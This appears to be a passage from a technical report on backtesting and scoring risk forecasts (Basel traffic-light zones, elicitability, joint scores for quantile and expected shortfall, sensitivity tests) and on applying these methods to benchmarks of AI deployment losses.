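Bank regulators count breaches of the 99% quantile of one-day losses over 250 trading days, and a correct model should have 2.5 on average. Up to four breaches put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows how often different cut-offs would lead to the wrong decision:

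| Reject the model if it has | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of accepting a model whose true breach rate is 2% | Chance of accepting a model whose true breach rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more breaches | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | Less than 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

With a pass mark of at most four breaches, a model with twice the intended breach rate still passes about 44% of the time. A stricter pass mark would reject many correct models. The Committee uses an amber zone because no single cut-off keeps both errors low.

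A benchmark of yearly aggregate loss gets only one observation a year, so it would need 250 years to match this test. Suppose an operator states a 99% quantile and has no breaches in ten years. That would happen 90% of the time if the quantile were right, 82% of the time if the true breach rate were 2%, and 60% of the time if it were 5%. Ten years without a breach therefore hardly distinguishes a good forecast from a bad one. Two breaches in ten years would be much more informative, because a correct forecast has only about a 0.4% chance of producing them.

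### Scores that favour honest forecasts

Counting breaches also ignores how far each forecast was from the loss. If losses are always between zero and $1 trillion, somebody could forecast $1 trillion on 99 days and zero on the hundredth. The breach rate would be exactly 1%, even though the forecasts would be useless.

One alternative is to give each forecast a penalty that depends on the loss that followed, and to prefer forecasters with a low average penalty. This works only if the penalty suits the metric being forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares three forecasters over 100,000 simulated days of a volatile asset price. The "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against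 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest average error relative to the forecast (0.87, against 0.97 for the statistician).

The same problem arises with System B, which has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Forecasting its expected loss of $10 million gives an average absolute error of $19.8 million. Forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of only $10 million, so anyone judged on absolute error would do best to forecast that B loses nothing.

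A risk metric is *elicitable* if forecasts of it can be scored so that only its true value gets the best average score. Forecasters who want a good score then have a reason to report what they believe. In the formulas below, a lower score is better, and y is the loss that occurs.

For the expected loss, the squared error works:

(x − y)²,

where x is the forecast. Its average is the variance of the loss plus the squared distance between x and the true mean, so it is lowest when x is the mean.

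For the quantile at level q, the score is

- q(y − x) if the loss is greater than the forecast;
- (1 − q)(x − y) if it is not.

At the 95% level (q = 0.95), each dollar of underestimation is penalized 19 times as heavily as a dollar of overestimation. Raising the forecast by a dollar adds 1 − q to the penalty when the loss is below the forecast and subtracts q when it is above. These effects balance on average when the loss has probability q of being below the forecast, which makes the forecast the q-quantile.

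### Why expected shortfall needs a partner

No such score exists for expected shortfall alone. Suppose one did. System A always loses $10 million, so its 95% expected shortfall is $10 million. System B has a 1% chance of losing $50 million and otherwise loses nothing, so its 95% expected shortfall is also $10 million. A forecast of $10 million would then have the best average score for each system.

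Now let a coin toss decide which of the two systems to run. The average score of any forecast is halfway between its averages for the separate systems, so $10 million must still be the best forecast. But the worst 5% of cases now consist of 0.5% with a loss of $50 million and 4.5% with a loss of $10 million, which gives

(0.5% × $50 million + 4.5% × $10 million) / 5% = $14 million.

The wrong answer would do better than the right one under the supposed score, so no such score can exist. Gneiting proved the general result and concluded that it was unclear how to compare forecasts of expected shortfall.

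Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, solved this problem by scoring expected shortfall and the quantile together. If v is the forecast quantile and e is the forecast expected shortfall, one suitable score for positive e is

[v + max(y − v, 0) / (1 − q)] / e + ln e.

The average of the part in square brackets is never less than the true expected shortfall, and equals it when v is the true quantile. This gives the forecaster a reason to get v right. If we call that average K, the average score is K/e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals K. With the right quantile, the best e is therefore the true expected shortfall. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) extends this approach to other tail metrics by pairing each with a quantile.

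Honest forecasts score better only on average, and for rare disasters that advantage can take a very long time to appear. System B's true 95% quantile is zero and its expected shortfall is $200 million. If a rival forecaster puts the expected shortfall at $10 million, then in a year without a disaster the honest forecast scores 5.3 and the rival 2.3, with amounts in millions and lower scores being better. In a disaster year the honest forecast scores about 105 and the rival about 2,002. Over many centuries, the honest forecast averages 6.3 a year and the rival 22.3. Over ten years, however, there is a 90% chance that no disaster happens and the rival scores better.

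### Comparing two forecasting methods

A traditional backtest checks whether one set of forecasts is consistent with the losses that followed. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, recommend adding a *comparative backtest*, which checks whether a new forecasting method has done better than the standard one. The analyst scores both methods on the same losses and divides the difference between their average scores by the standard error of that difference. The new method passes if it is significantly better and fails if it is significantly worse. If the difference is not significant, the result falls in a middle zone and needs further investigation.

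Requiring a method to beat an established standard shifts the burden of proof to the bank. In a traditional backtest, a method passes unless the regulator can show that it is wrong, so having little data helps the bank. When the method has to beat a standard, having little data leaves it in the middle zone. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, compare this requirement with drug trials, in which a company has to show that its product works.

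Fissler and colleagues also simulated a market in which the average return changed every day. The first forecasting method used each day's average, while the second used only the overall distribution of returns. With 250 days of data, a comparative test of the quantile and expected shortfall together correctly passed the first method 87% of the time. Traditional tests often accept the second method, because its forecasts can be right on average even though they leave out useful information.

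For AI, the standard could be a simple forecast that past rates will continue, like the one Williams and colleagues compared with their simulated deployments. There is little reason to trust a complicated benchmark that cannot beat such a forecast, even if it passes a breach count.

### Whether expected shortfall can be tested

An analyst can check one forecaster's expected shortfall even though the measure is not elicitable on its own. For instance, the analyst can take the periods in which the loss exceeded the quantile and check whether the average loss in those periods matches the forecast expected shortfall. Comparing forecasters does require a suitable score, such as the joint score. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2017) cites a 2013 headline in the magazine *Risk* claiming that expected shortfall, the proposed replacement for the quantile, "cannot be back-tested". That claim confuses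 checking one forecaster with comparing several.

Kratz and colleagues propose an even simpler check, based on expected shortfall being roughly the average of several quantiles. For the 97.5% expected shortfall, these could be at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. The analyst counts how many losses fall between each pair of neighbouring quantiles and how many exceed the highest, then tests whether the counts match the forecast. In simulations, using at least four quantiles was much better at detecting faulty models than counting how many losses exceed a single quantile.

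If losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average of the four quantiles is only about 6% below the true expected shortfall, but the approximation is poor for very heavy tails. For a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1, the average is 1.9 times the 97.5% quantile, while the true expected shortfall is 11 times that quantile. With tails this heavy, a model could estimate all four quantiles correctly and still miss most of the expected shortfall.

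Kou and Peng argue instead that a better joint score does not guarantee a better forecast of expected shortfall, and System B shows that they are right. A forecaster who states the correct quantile of zero and an incorrect expected shortfall of $280 million gets an average score of 6.35. One who states a quantile of $20 million and the correct expected shortfall gets 6.38, which is worse. This is a good reason to make both forecasters use the same quantile before comparing their expected shortfalls, but it doesn't make expected shortfall untestable.

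The far tail is a more serious problem. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that average scores cannot reliably distinguish tail exponents, even if forecasters report the whole loss distribution. Suppose nearly all incidents come from a distribution with a tail exponent of 2, but one in a billion comes from a distribution with an exponent of 1.1. The mixture has an exponent of 1.1, because the heavier tail determines the probability of the largest losses, yet almost any data set would look as if it came from the lighter distribution alone. An analyst therefore has to treat the exponent partly as an assumption.

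### Testing when no catastrophe has happened

Without a record of catastrophes, an analyst can test lower thresholds and shorter periods. Bank regulators test one-day losses, partly because a bank's positions change too much over longer periods, and they test each trading desk at 97.5% as well as 99%. If the retailer forecast the 95% quantile of its daily refund losses, it would expect losses to exceed the forecast on about 18 days a year, enough to find a large error fairly soon.

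This is evidence about catastrophes only if large losses follow the same pattern as smaller ones. Nolde and Ziegel make this assumption in one of their methods, which fits a curve to the largest 60 of 500 observations and extends it into the tail. That method would not work for the refund agent, whose $2 million loss comes from somebody discovering and sharing an exploit. This should happen on about one day in 12,000, and ordinary wrong refunds contain no information about it. Estimating yearly losses from daily ones also requires an assumption about how losses on different days are related.

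Another option is to test the parts of the benchmark separately. For SaferAI's model of cyberattacks, an analyst could compare the estimated number of attacks with police records and the estimated damage with insurance claims. But the total will be right only if the model also combines the parts correctly. For example, each of the thousand deployments considered earlier has a 1% chance of failing. An analyst could confirm that figure almost perfectly and still not know whether the 99% expected shortfall of the deployments' total loss is $19 million or $1 billion.

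Researchers can test a benchmark on simulated data, where they know the right answer. Nolde and Ziegel generated losses from a process they had chosen, gave several forecasting methods the latest 500 observations at a time, and compared 5,000 forecasts with the best possible ones. Some methods that assumed the wrong distribution still had almost exactly the right share of breaches at the 99% level. To test an AI benchmark this way, researchers could simulate a world with known risks, generate the incident reports and test results that an analyst would see, and check whether the benchmark recovers the true ranking. Success would show only that the benchmark works in worlds like the simulated one, which may differ from the real world.

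Researchers can also try to predict past incidents from earlier information. Kratz and colleagues tested their method on share prices from a period that included the 2008 financial crisis. For AI, an analyst could use only what people knew at the end of 2023 to forecast losses in 2024 and 2025. Later knowledge must not influence the forecasts. This is hard to ensure if a language model acts as the expert, as one did for most of SaferAI's scenarios, because its training data may describe the incidents. The test should also include harms that never happened, because otherwise a method that predicts every possible disaster would look excellent. A good record on past incidents is relevant only if future systems fail in similar ways. There are also few past years to test on, whereas Jones and colleagues could test their forecasts on tens of thousands of new queries.

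### How often the ranking changes

A decision-maker may not need accurate totals if one deployment is better under every reasonable assumption. A sensitivity test can show whether it is:

1. Choose plausible values for the tail exponent, the dependence between failures, the exposure and the level of the metric.
2. Calculate the loss from both deployments for every combination of these values.
3. Report how often the ranking changes, and which assumptions change it.

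Here is an invented example. A company's staff lose $40 million a year through ordinary mistakes, with no variation. Replacing them with ten AI deployments would cut ordinary losses to $5 million. But each deployment would have a 0.2% chance a year of a severe failure costing at least $10 million, with a Pareto distribution of costs. The severe failures may be independent, or one cause may hit all ten deployments and cost each the same amount. If customers make as many requests as before, the AI deployments have these losses, in millions of dollars:

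| Tail exponent | Expected loss | 95% expected shortfall | 99% expected shortfall, independent failures | 99% expected shortfall, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 13 | 33 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 5.6 | 17 | 53 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 49 | 212 | 225 |

The test also includes a case in which customers make twice as many requests because AI makes the service so convenient. Ordinary losses and the cost of each severe failure then double, and so does every figure in the table. The staff figure stays at $40 million because it is for the original amount of work.

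Three exponents, two kinds of dependence, two levels of exposure and three metrics make 36 combinations. If the company's main estimate uses an exponent of 1.5, independent failures, the original number of requests and the 95% expected shortfall, AI looks better, at $17 million against $40 million. But AI looks worse in 15 of the 36 combinations.

That share is not the probability that the ranking is wrong, since it depends on which values the company chose to include. Leaving out the 99% level would reduce it to 4 in 24. It is more useful to change one assumption at a time while holding the others fixed:

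| Assumption varied | Settings of the other assumptions | Settings in which the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 12 | 11 |
| Tail exponent | 12 | 5 |
| Dependence | 18 | 1 |
| Exposure | 18 | 1 |

In this example, people who disagree about the ranking probably disagree about how much the worst years should count, which more data would not settle. The tail exponent is the next most important factor. Dependence matters little here because severe failures are rare, but it could matter much more if they were frequent. At the 95% level it makes no difference, since every year with a severe failure is among the worst 5% whether or not the failures are shared. The range for exposure also matters, because if requests tripled instead of doubling, the main estimate for AI would rise to $51 million and the ranking would change.

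The test cannot reveal a mistake that all 36 combinations share. If the company left out a kind of harm that AI causes, AI could look better in every combination and still be worse.

### When the metric has consequences

A bank in the green zone has a multiplier of 1.50 in its capital calculation. Five breaches raise it to 1.70 and ten raise it to 2.00, and the regulator may bar a bank in the red zone from using its own model. These consequences give banks a reason to improve their forecasts, but also to improve their test results by other means. In one of Nolde and Ziegel's simulations, choosing methods by their traditional backtest results led to an unreasonable ranking. Yu and colleagues warn of the same danger for AI safety benchmarks and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

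An operator judged on a quantile can lower it by moving losses beyond it. Suppose System A's 95% quantile is $10 million, and its operator pays a fee in proportion to that quantile. The operator then signs a contract under which a vendor covers its routine losses, and in return the operator accepts a 4% chance each year of having to pay $300 million. The quantile and the fee both fall to zero, but the expected loss rises to $12 million and the 95% expected shortfall rises from $10 million to $240 million.

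Using expected shortfall would remove the benefit of that contract, but an operator can also manipulate expected shortfall by understating the chance of disaster. If System B's operator claims that the chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the 95% expected shortfall falls from $200 million to $20 million. Ten years without a disaster would be likely either way, so somebody other than the operator should estimate the probability.

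An operator can also make its record look better by leaving gaps in it. The Basel Committee's rules therefore count a day as a breach if either the bank's profit or loss or its forecast is unavailable. They also require the bank to explain every breach, and they exclude fees and commissions from the profits used in the test, because steady income could hide trading losses. A regulator of AI systems could likewise count a week with missing incident logs as a breach and bar operators from subtracting savings on staff from the harm they report.
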